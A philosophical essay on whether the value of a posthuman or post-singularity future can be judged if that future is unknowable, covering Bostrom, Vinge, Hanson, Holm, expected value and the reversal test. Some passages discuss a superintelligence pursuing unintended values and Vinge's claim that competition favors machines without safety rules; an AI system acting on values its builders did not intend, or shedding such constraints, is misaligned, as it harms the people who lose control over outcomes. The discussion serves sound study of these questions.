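# Whether the Value of a Radically Transformed Future Can Be Judged If That Future Is Unknowable

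## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

A radically transformed future is one in which the basic conditions of life, mind or society differ from ours at least as much as ours differ from those of other apes. People who write about such futures tend to claim both that nobody alive today can know what such a future would be like and that it would be far better or far worse than the present. These claims are in tension, because people normally rank one thing above another based on something they know about both. Whether anyone can reasonably hold both claims is a question about value and foresight, and it bears on arguments over human enhancement, artificial intelligence and how much weight the distant future deserves.

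The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes both claims within a few lines of *Transhumanist Values* (2005). Bostrom writes that chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophies, and that humans may understand posthumans no better. (A posthuman is a biological or artificial descendant of humans that is no longer human. The word does not imply improvement.) Yet Bostrom also finds it "not farfetched" that the ways of living beyond our reach include some "extremely valuable" ones. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, makes similar claims in *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman writes that humanity is "past the event horizon", a reference to the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no signal escapes. Altman thinks it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but that the future "can be vastly better than the present". Altman also expects people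 in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, so at least some of this optimism rests on parts of the future that Altman thinks are foreseeable.

Predictions of disaster raise the same difficulty, because anyone who calls posthuman life worthless is also judging its value. The ethicist Søren Holm (2016), in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, concludes that assessing the ethical desirability of such a future is "close to impossible". If so, this counts against both enthusiasts and pessimists.

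### What would count as a radical transformation

The comparison with apes gives a rough threshold. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* has a more concrete one. Bostrom there calls a condition of civilization posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- more than a trillion people
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- a large share of the population with cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
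- near-complete control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering becoming rare
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these

Bostrom admits that the list is vague and somewhat arbitrary. It also does not exactly match the comparison to apes. A trillion people who lived, thought and governed themselves much as we do would qualify on numbers alone, but it would be odd to say that they differed from us as we differ from chimpanzees. Bostrom estimates that the human population has already grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and reaching a trillion would take only about another hundredfold increase. The lifespan criterion, by contrast, requires a larger increase than the one since the Pleistocene. We live perhaps three times as long as our Pleistocene ancestors, and living 500 years would be roughly another sevenfold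 increase.

The features also differ in how much we can infer from them about the future's value. Nearly everyone would count the near-disappearance of psychological suffering as a gain, other things being equal, but we can't tell from a population figure how well lives go. So a person who learns only that the future will be "posthuman" knows very little about whether to welcome it, but may learn quite a lot by finding out which of these features it will have.

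Three main routes lead to such a future. The transition is the change along any of them, whether fast or slow. One route is altered biology. If medicine controlled ageing so well that people of every age had the mortality risk of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years, twice the threshold on the list. Drugs and other interventions in the brain could also change mood, personality, romantic attachment and moral character.

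Uploading would transfer a human mind to a computer. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, for instance by slicing preserved tissue under an array of microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the scans and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the whole structure. Bostrom points out that the better the scan and the faster the computer, the less anyone needs to understand about how brains produce thought. If the method worked, the result would be a software mind with the original's memories and personality. Such a mind would not age. It could live in a virtual world of its choosing, and it could be copied in minutes or hours, like a large file. Uploading would therefore meet several conditions on the list, namely those for lifespan, control of the senses and population size.

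The remaining route is superhuman AI. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge took up the idea and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge thought humans could not foresee what would happen after that. The feedback loop alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because designers make the easy improvements first. An explosion occurs only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

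Forecasters disagree about whether this is months away or a decade or more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Most people now alive can expect to live past even the later date, so they may have to decide whether to hurry the transition, delay it or try to prevent it.

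### Three questions about value

We can't infer from any of this whether reaching such a future would be good. Near the start of *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom calls growing technological power "technological development" rather than "progress", because "progress" implies that things are getting better. Even with neutral wording, the question "Would a radically transformed future be better?" can mean at least three things, and people easily confuse them.

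The question can be whether an individual life in that future would go better, for the one living it, than a life now. This is the main question in Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). The value of a life in this sense is separate from the moral status of the person. Someone who dies of a painful illness at 15, after years of poverty and isolation, has a worse life than someone who has eighty years of joy and friendship, but matters just as much. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good in this sense, and that for most people now living, some way of becoming posthuman could be very good for them.

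Bostrom's argument builds up from small improvements. He asks you to imagine that your knee stops hurting, your mind clears, and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. Few would deny that these are gains. The improvements then continue until your 170th birthday, by which time there is music as much better than Mozart as Mozart is than bad Muzak. Bostrom concedes that beyond that point our imagination gradually fails. Enthusiasts sometimes make the conclusion sound stronger than it is. It applies only to *some* posthuman lives, and Bostrom says outright that others could be wretched.

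Whether that world as a whole would be better than ours is a different question, and knowing that it contains good lives isn't enough to answer it. Suppose a thousand posthumans live superbly for centuries while eight billion ordinary humans lose their livelihoods and their say in how the world runs. The posthumans' lives are better than ours, but the world is very probably worse. Or suppose there are a trillion people, each with a life worth living but slightly worse than the average life today. Some philosophers would call that world better because it contains much more total well-being, while others would call it worse because the average has dropped.

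These philosophers disagree about axiology. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and by how much. An outcome here is a complete way things could turn out, including everything that matters to its value, such as how many lives there are, how well each goes, who gets what, and perhaps what happens to other animals. Bostrom deliberately leaves most of this aside in his defense of posthuman lives.

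Whether we should bring such a future about is a separate question. A world can be better than ours and still be one we ought not to pursue, because getting there would be too dangerous or would wrong people. Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels, which bear on different questions. The claims that it cannot be achieved, or would cost or risk too much, are objections to the attempt. The claim that it would be bad for society, through inequality or conflict, is mostly an objection to the resulting world. The claim that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones concerns the lives themselves.

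At the remaining level, "We couldn't benefit", an objector can grant that posthuman lives are as good as ours or better, and still hold that it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans. One ground for this is that if a posthuman descended from me were too different to *be* me, its happiness would do me no more good than a stranger's. Bostrom replied in the earlier essay that we might still prefer future people to be posthuman, if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist. The reply seems fair, but it relies on the value of other people's lives rather than on our own benefit.

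### Credence and expected value

Nobody gets to choose an outcome directly. People choose acts, such as funding a technology or banning it, and each act could lead to several outcomes. How strongly someone believes that a given outcome will follow is their credence in it, a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The standard way to combine credences with values is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. In symbols, if an act could lead to outcomes with values *v*₁, *v*₂, and so on, and the credences in them are *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on, then

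EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

The outcomes must exclude one another and between them cover every possibility, so the credences add up to 1.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that without the transition the future is worth 10 for certain, and that with it there are three possibilities.

| Outcome of the transition | Value | Credence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
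| Much like now | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | −50 | 0.2 | −10 |

The products add up to 25, which is more than 10, so on these figures the transition is the better bet. A more pessimistic person with credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gets 20 + 4 − 20 = 4 and should prefer no transition. The two people assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in how likely they think each one is.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Keep the credences in the table and make the catastrophe worse: at −125 the two options tie, and below that the transition loses. Or leave the catastrophe alone and lower flourishing from 100 to 20. The order of the outcomes has not changed, with flourishing still best and catastrophe still worst, but the total falls to 1 and the verdict flips. This is why an axiology has to include "by how much". Knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough to choose between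 gambles. (The zero point is harmless. Add 1,000 to every value and both options rise by 1,000.)

In an expected value calculation about the far future, the thesis that some posthuman lives would be very good shows at most that something like the top row belongs in the table. The gloomy person has the same top row and still rejects the bet. Ignorance of which outcome will come about does not by itself prevent a judgment, because expected value is meant for choices made without knowing what will happen. Prediction comes in degrees, as Bostrom notes. Someone who cannot name the outcome may still be able to rule one out, or have grounds for thinking one likelier than another.

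### Not knowing a ranking, and there being none

The table depends on the assumption that each outcome has a value on a common scale. There are two different reasons you might not have a value to enter. The first is that the value exists but you don't know it. If two sealed envelopes contain cash, you don't know whether one holds more or they hold the same amount, but you could find out by opening them. You can still calculate when you are uncertain in this way. If you think flourishing is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40, you can enter the average, 70.

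For other pairs, there may be no answer to find. Some philosophers hold that certain things are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, however much we know about them. Bostrom allows that some pairs of possible lives differ so much that comparing them is "arguably impossible", and assumes only that for *some* pairs one life is definitely better. This assumption is enough for his argument, whose conclusion is about some posthuman lives, but it does not help anyone compare our world with the particular one that the transition will produce, because that pair might be incomparable. If it is, there is no correct figure to enter in the value column, and splitting one's credence between 100 and 40 would misdescribe the situation.

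Holm's verdict that assessment is "close to impossible" could be true either because we don't know the ranking or because there isn't one. Better forecasts, or a few years of living with posthumans, might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

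## What "unknowable" can mean

Better forecasts can help someone rank a future only if that future can be forecast at all. Writers who call a radically transformed future unknowable deny that it can be, but to very different degrees. Some mean little more than that nobody can predict the details.

### From the black hole to the goldfish

Much of the current usage comes from Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. In that piece, he compared the change that would follow the creation of minds greater than ours to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

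Altman had in mind the event horizon, the edge of a black hole. Nobody outside can see past it, but general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, still describes what happens to someone who falls through. At the black hole's center, the theory's equations break down. If the transition is like an event horizon, we can't observe what lies beyond it but might still have a sound theory of it. Comparing the transition to the center makes the much stronger claim that our theories fail as well.

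In the 1993 essay, Vinge gave some grounds for the stronger claim. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation seemed to lead to the unknowable within decades. This is rather thin evidence. It shows that novelists had trouble writing about characters cleverer than themselves, but a novelist needs far more detail than someone who only wants to know whether the future will be better.

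Vinge's other argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast, and we could follow its thoughts if we had enough time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge's example was a dog's mind run at enormous speed. He evidently thought that a thousand years of living this way would not give the dog any human insight, and he suspected that strongly superhuman minds might stand to us as we stand to the dog.

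In a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge nevertheless predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and could grow or shrink to suit a problem. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds connected only by narrow channels. He also thought that some notions of ethics would still apply and that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. Vinge inferred these claims about value from a description of posthuman minds, which he could not have done if he knew nothing about them.

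Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, quotes Vinge as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In other interviews, Vinge explained this claim by contrasting a goldfish with Mark Twain. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, he could learn how our world works in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, records a version from 2008 in which the goldfish could not understand the interview itself. The comparison comes from Vinge's interviews and later discussions, not from the 1993 essay to which people often attribute it.

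Twain could not have predicted the internet, but he could have understood it once someone told him about it. A goldfish could not understand it even then. Vinge thought that past inventions had only put people in Twain's position, and that superhuman intelligence would put us in the goldfish's.

### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson thought people had discussed Vinge's idea a great deal without examining it closely. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list for technology enthusiasts. Vinge remarked that his critics had usually doubted whether machines could ever equal human minds. This group mostly accepted that they could, and attacked the claim of unknowability instead.

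Bostrom began by separating three claims that people had combined under the name "singularity". The first is that technological change will become extremely fast. The second is that someone will create superintelligence. The third, which Bostrom labeled "Unpredictability", is that we know little about the world afterwards and cannot find out more. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, superintelligence might behave in ways that we can partly foresee, or very fast change might go in a direction that everyone expected.

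Bostrom doubted the last claim and thought it did harm because it tended to create "a mental block". He argued that if we were convinced of it, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we could not tell how anything we did now would affect the world after it. This seems right about the world afterwards, but people might also want to influence the transition itself. Someone who knew nothing about life after the transition could still prefer one in which fewer people died.

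He then offered predictions of his own. One was that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading outward in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Another was that if many independent agents competed with one another, economic reasoning would predict some of their behavior. His most ambitious proposal, the track hypothesis, goes roughly as follows:

1. Humans will create the superintelligences or posthumans that run the later world, or will become them, so humans can influence what those beings value.
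2. A being with very advanced technology can make the world conform closely to its values, and it will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Only a fairly small number of values are likely to be common among the most influential people when someone builds the first superintelligence.
4. Each of those values picks out an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favors.
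5. The world will therefore probably settle into one of these attractors, and matter everywhere within reach will gradually take the corresponding form.

A "track" is a course of events that leads to one of the attractors. Bostrom did not claim to know which track we are on. The hypothesis narrows an unlimited range of possible futures to a short list, which is much easier to think about. If the winning value is pleasure, for example, the universe ends up containing as much pleasure as physics allows. Even then, Bostrom conceded, we might not be able to work out which physical structures would produce the most pleasure, or understand what that pleasure would feel like.

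Step 1 is the weakest. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Vinge gave a reason to expect such a mistake in his 1993 essay. He argued that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favor machines without them. If he was right, the list of possible tracks must include aims that no influential person holds, so it is no longer short. Step 5 also depends on a single value winning, but several powers with different aims might fight or bargain indefinitely. Bostrom only said he suspected there wouldn't be several such powers.

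Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He defined prediction as giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. For example, before the 1996 American presidential election, well-informed people could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole, though nobody was certain he would. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions of this kind about a world dominated by AI.

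We can at least exclude some possibilities. Relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible for posthumans too. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. So we can discover new limits on future technology without new physics and without knowing what the technology will be.

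Limits like these tell us something about how posthumans could live. Someone at one end of a civilization a thousand light years across would wait at least two thousand years for an answer from the other end, so the civilization couldn't be one quick-thinking mind. But Nielsen admitted that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future political or economic institutions. We would probably need to know about those institutions to tell whether people's lives went well.

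Nielsen's test for predictability also has a technical flaw. Whether someone gives equal probabilities to all the possibilities depends on how they divide the possibilities up. Someone who thinks the future is as likely to be better than the present as not gives each of those two possibilities a probability of a half. If they then split "not better" into "about as good" and "worse", the probabilities become a half, a quarter and a quarter, although they have learned nothing. Equal probabilities are therefore a poor sign of complete ignorance.

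Vinge's goldfish comparison seems to place all creatures on one scale of intelligence and to assume that none of them can understand a creature far above it. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can. On this view, understanding another mind depends on whether you can think abstractly at all and how much you know about minds in general. Even very stupid computers can represent almost anything that a programmer spells out in enough detail. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point using computer hardware as an analogy. A computer with a lot of memory differs only in degree from one with very little, but any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch. Sullivan saw no evidence of a further difference in kind above human intelligence.

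A thing can be comprehensible in principle and still be too long or complicated for anyone to take in. Hanson answered that groups of people already understand and manage systems that no single member could. This is a good answer to the worry about size, but not to the problem of timing. Twain needed a guide from the future, and we have to judge the future before anyone can explain it to us, so it isn't enough that we could understand the explanation. Hanson replied that people can develop the new concepts themselves, and he pointed to how much they had learned about quantum computers in a few years of serious work. The example is encouraging, but humans set out to design quantum computers, and we may not design most of what posthumans do.

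Hanson therefore thought that our view of the future gradually fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has. On this picture, we know less about 2100 than about 2030, but there is no date beyond which we can know nothing. Hanson also noted that Vinge liked to think about life after the singularity, which made little sense if nobody could know anything about it.

The programmer Hal Finney suggested that even the comparison with insects supports a more hopeful conclusion. An insect doesn't understand anything, so it is unfair to ask whether it understands people. But it acts on a crude model of the world, and we can ask whether that model works when the insect meets a human. A butterfly flees from large animals, which serves it well because some humans chase butterflies. By analogy, we might predict the simple things about posthumans that matter to us, even if most of their mental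 life is beyond us. However, I think the analogy can also support the opposite conclusion.

 A butterfly's instincts protect it from a child with a net, but they are no help when a developer paves over its meadow.

Anders Sandberg, who writes on human enhancement, had earlier distinguished three things that people call a singularity, and the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reported them in the exchange:

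- The Transcension is a change into something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

The Wall is a fact about us, because its date depends on how much we know, whereas the Transcension is supposed to be a fact about the future. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because discussions of it tend to end with the claim that we can't predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Yudkowsky (2007) later distinguished three different schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves that can be extrapolated.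 Someone who uses such curves to date the transition and describe life well beyond it can't also say that prediction stops there.

In reply, Vinge conceded a good deal. He said that the Wall was part of what he had meant, and that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks the point at which a simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. On that reading, the black hole comparison no longer implies that description is impossible. He restated his claim as the view that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and said he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a human's but draws on extraordinarily good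 intuition. Vinge even said that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death", which comes close to Bostrom's point about steering.

Vinge's intuition still favored the strong version, and he kept the strong wording. In an interview after retiring from teaching, he told Blaschke that the later world is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". Ottinger (2011), in *a chat with vernor vinge*, quotes him as calling the consequences "essentially unknowable" and immediately adding that they could be extremely positive. These two statements are consistent if "unknowable" means "qualitatively less understandable", or if "could be" expresses only a possibility. They conflict if nobody can know anything about the consequences and Vinge meant that a good outcome is likely.

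The phrase "on our side" also matters because Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon that recedes as they approach it. The same future could therefore be unknowable to people who stay as they are but quite intelligible to people who change along with it.

### Four grades of unknowability

A future is *unpredictable* if nobody can foretell its events but we can describe the possibilities. The result of the American presidential election of 2096 is an example. Most ordinary methods of judgment still work, because we can say which results would be better, give each one a credence, and calculate an expected value. If the track hypothesis is true, a radically transformed future may be no worse than unpredictable in its main outlines, since we could list the tracks and compare them.

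A future is *unimaginable* if we can understand a description of it but can't picture its experiences from the inside. Vinge's idea of minds that copy and merge is an example. Suppose someone makes a copy of herself on Monday, and the two live apart until Sunday, when they merge and keep both sets of memories. We can understand this and work out some of the consequences. The merged person will remember two different Wednesdays, and she may have made conflicting promises on them. But we can't picture what it is like to remember two Wednesdays as equally one's own. We can still judge whatever doesn't depend on that feeling, such as whether she agreed to the merger and whether it harmed anyone else. It is harder to judge how good the experience is for her, though reports from people who had tried it would be some evidence.

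A future is *inconceivable* if we lack the concepts to describe it. A Roman senator could not have asked whether governments should grant patents on software, because he had no concept of software. Like Twain, and unlike a goldfish, he could have learned the concept from a visitor, but without one he was no more able than the goldfish to consider the question. He could still have judged that a world two thousand years later would be worse, other things being equal, if many people in it were starving, and he would have been right whatever else that world contained. He could also have suspected that it would contain goods and evils he had no words for, but he couldn't have said how they would balance. This kind of unawareness makes expected value hard to calculate.

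A future is *opaque* if nobody can know anything in advance that bears on its value. Clear examples are hard to find. If someone fills a sealed box by a method you know nothing about, you still know that the contents are smaller than the box, so it can't hold a house. For a future to be opaque, we must lack even clues of that sort about its value, which leaves us no basis for judging it. Anyone who calls a future opaque and also says that it would probably be wonderful, or probably be terrible, is contradicting themselves. Holm's dilemma about assessment, and a similar impasse that the philosopher David Roden describes, are strongest against futures that are opaque or nearly so.

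The other three grades need not occur together. If we knew that pleasure would be the winning value, we might be able to predict a universe full of maximal pleasure and still be unable to imagine it. The next election is unpredictable, but everyone can imagine either candidate winning. A future also doesn't become opaque just because we lack concepts for most of it. Suppose we learned that a future would contain no conscious beings, although its machines would do things we have no words for. Most people would feel able to judge that future on its lack of consciousness alone, and most of them would judge it a disaster.

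So showing that a future is opaque takes much more than showing that it is strange. Vinge's examples of the dog and the goldfish support the view that posthuman life will be unimaginable and largely inconceivable. To show that it is opaque, someone would also have to argue that everything relevant to its value lies in the part we can't conceive, and nobody in the 1998 exchange argued for that.

### Predicting from a known aim

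Bostrom's track hypothesis relies on a kind of prediction that works even when we can't foresee the steps. Suppose a good club player plays the world chess champion. You can confidently predict that the champion will win, even though you can't say what the champion will play on move ten. If you could reliably predict every move, you could play as well as the champion yourself.

The rating system that chess players use makes this precise. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

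E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. The formula contains no information about openings, tactics or any particular move. As the gap widens, you become worse at guessing the champion's moves and better at guessing the result.

The prediction depends on knowing that the champion wants to win. If the opponent is the champion's young daughter, the champion may be trying to lose without letting her notice. Or the two may be playing giveaway chess, a variant in which the winner is the first to lose all their pieces. An onlooker who assumes the usual rules will predict exactly the wrong final position. A beginner whose aim you had misread might still reach the result you expected by accident, but an expert almost certainly won't.

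Even when we know an agent's aim, we can predict only the outcomes that the aim specifies. We can expect a chess champion to win, but not that any particular bishop will survive, because the champion will sacrifice it whenever that helps. Similarly, knowing that a superintelligence would get what it wanted would not reassure us if it would sacrifice human well-being to do so. The method also works only when one side is clearly stronger. If two champions play each other, we can't predict the winner from the fact that both want to win.

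Eliezer Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 exchange is a good test of these conditions. He wrote that he could not model the singularity but was sure enough that it would be good, two claims that seem to be in tension. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be influenced by it, and better equipped to bring it about. (He later abandoned this view.) This is a prediction from an aim, so it does not require anyone to foresee what the superintelligences would do, but it does require that they would aim at the good once they had found it. Yudkowsky recognized that he was also assuming moral questions have true answers, and he said that if they don't, he "could be suicidally wrong".

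In the same exchange, Bostrom rejected the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent being will decide to pursue a worthy goal. He thought this could at most be a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to see why anyone would build one. If he is right, a more intelligent being is more likely to get what it wants, but its intelligence gives us no reason to think we should be glad of the result.

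Some predictions about a superintelligence hold for almost any aim it might have. Bostrom's wave of colonization is probably one, since extra matter and energy would help a superintelligence make park benches as much as happy people. Because the prediction holds for almost any aim, it doesn't help us judge whether the resulting future would be good. That judgment requires evidence about the aim, such as what the builders of the first superintelligence want and how reliably they can give a machine the values they intend.

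## The argument that an unknowable future cannot be judged in advance

A person who recommends a future needs some evidence about how good it will be. Holm asks what follows if nobody has such evidence. He criticizes transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and especially those who look forward to the singularity. They tend to say both that the singularity will change everything and that we should want it. Holm argues that they have to give up one of these claims.

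### Opaque or transparent

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The future after the singularity is either opaque or transparent.
2. If it is opaque, nobody can give a reason to think it good, so nobody can give a reason to promote it.
3. If it is transparent, we can weigh it like any other proposal, but then no radical break separates it from the present.
4. So anyone who recommends the singularity must either withdraw the recommendation or stop talking about a radical break.

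Step 2 is nearly right. Someone might have a reason to head towards an unknowable future because of what happens on the way, for instance if the research needed to build superhuman minds also cured malaria. But that is a reason to do the research, and it would be just as strong if everyone stopped work once malaria was gone.

The problem is the word "transparent". If it only means "not opaque", step 1 is true by definition, but step 3 is false, because a single clue about a future's value makes it non-opaque, and we could have one clue about an otherwise utterly strange world. If "transparent" means that we can see the future about as clearly as we see next year, step 3 is plausible, but step 1 leaves out every future we can see in part. The argument works only if one meaning makes both steps true, and there doesn't seem to be one.

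Holm could reply that the middle ground is empty in practice, because singularity theorists themselves describe the singularity as opaque. Some do, but in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term in the literature, and only one, the "prediction horizon", includes unpredictability in its definition. Another is the "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organization in which, for example, artificial intelligences might succeed humanity. That is surely a radical break, yet people who expect it can consistently claim to know something about what comes after.

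One might reason from earlier transitions, for instance. When single cells joined to form animals, they kept their different roles but came to depend on the larger body. Sandberg suggests that such cases could, by analogy, give us some evidence about how humans might one day merge into a larger organism. The evidence would be weak, but it would bear on value, since most of us would care whether people could still leave that organism.

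Physics provides a firmer clue. Sandberg notes that because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the 10,000th and 20,000th years of its expansion, that volume could increase at most eightfold. A population growing by only 0.1% a year would multiply about 22,000 times over the same period, leaving each person about 1/2,700 of the earlier share of matter and energy. So population growth must almost stop, or people must live on very little. We can't tell how much posthumans would mind, and Sandberg adds that growth in knowledge or culture may not face the same limits. Still, people who hope for endless growth in both population and material wealth can already know that they won't get it.

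In *The Singularity Is Near*, which Holm cites, Kurzweil takes the middle position. He grants that it is hard to see past the event horizon of the singularity, but points out that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He also compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very reliably.

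Kurzweil's comparison with a gas gives his argument less support than it needs. Physicists have checked thermodynamics against countless gases, whereas we will see at most one transition, and how well it goes may depend on something as particular as who builds the first superhuman machine. Kurzweil's record is also mixed. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but AI has advanced enormously without such models, which nobody has yet built. A person who trusted his curves would have been right to expect powerful machine minds but wrong about what kind of minds they would be. The kind of mind probably matters more than its power when judging its value.

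Holm's argument therefore fails as a proof, but it leaves a reasonable demand that anyone who cites a feature of the future as a reason to want it must show that we can know about that feature. Even then, the reason may not settle whether that future is desirable. If we knew only that nobody would fall ill after the transition, we would have one reason to favor it but wouldn't know what other considerations to weigh.

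### Hope, fear and staying put

If we can't know what a future would be like, we have no grounds for either dread or enthusiasm about it. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too quickly for any being with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up, and turn inhabited planets into more productive material. Readers find this world appalling because Stross, who invented it, can stipulate what it is like, which nobody facing real posthumans could do. Roden adds that we can't even assume that a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans.

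Pessimists may answer that they don't need to know what posthuman life is like, because they know what it would replace, including friendship, music and the people alive today. This is a good reason for fear if they have grounds to think that the transition would destroy these things. But if they have such grounds, they know something that bears on the future's value, so the future isn't opaque to them. If it were strictly opaque, nobody could say whether friendship would survive.

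Holm concludes that when the future is opaque, it is "not irrational" to prefer to keep what we have. This modest claim permits that preference without requiring it. If you are in a comfortable room and know nothing about what lies behind a sealed door, you make no mistake by staying. But it is hard to see what mistake you would make by going through, either.

Most people would feel that staying is more sensible. But if the room were a torture chamber, most would take the door at once, because they assume that whatever is behind it is unlikely to be as bad as torture. The person in the comfortable room similarly assumes that whatever is behind the door is unlikely to be as good as what they have. Both assumptions may well be reasonable. For example, there are more ways to wreck a complicated thing than to improve it, which favors caution. But that is a belief about what the unknown is probably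 like, and someone totally ignorant of what is behind the door would have no such belief, and so no more reason to stay than to go.

The phrase "what we have" also makes one of the options look more fixed than it is. A world that avoided the transition would still go through centuries of wars, epidemics and inventions, so the choice is between two uncertain futures, even if one of them starts from somewhere familiar. A better argument is that we should stay put *for now*, since we might be able to make the transition later but not to reverse it. That argument depends on the order in which we act and doesn't require the present to be better.

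### The reversal test

Someone who prefers the present to a future they know nothing about may simply be attached to whatever already exists. Psychologists call such a preference status quo bias when it is irrational. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that this bias explains much of the opposition to human enhancement. One writer they criticize is Holm, who in 1994 doubted that a general rise in intelligence would benefit anyone and asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be "if all could go there".

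Part of their evidence is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers asked everyone to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2% chose the combination they already had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the better service at the higher price. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it looks as if many people preferred their own arrangement because they already had it.

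To detect this bias in an ethical argument, Bostrom and Ord suggest considering the opposite change. Suppose someone thinks that if a safe, cheap treatment made everyone slightly more intelligent, the overall results would be bad. We can then ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly *less* intelligent. If they say no, they believe that the present level is better than either a little more or a little less. They might be right, but they now have to explain why we happen to be at such a favorable point.

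Without some further reason, we should doubt that a small change in average intelligence would be bad in both directions, because that would be a coincidence. Let *g*(*x*) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is *x*, and suppose that *g* has no sudden jumps. If *g*(*x* − *d*) and *g*(*x* + *d*) are both lower than *g*(*x*), then *g* must reach a peak somewhere between *x* − *d* and *x* + *d*. Suppose that the peaks are 20 points apart and that we have no idea where we stand in relation to them. For a change of 1 point in either direction, the interval is 2 points wide, so the chance that it contains a peak is 2 in 20, or 10%.

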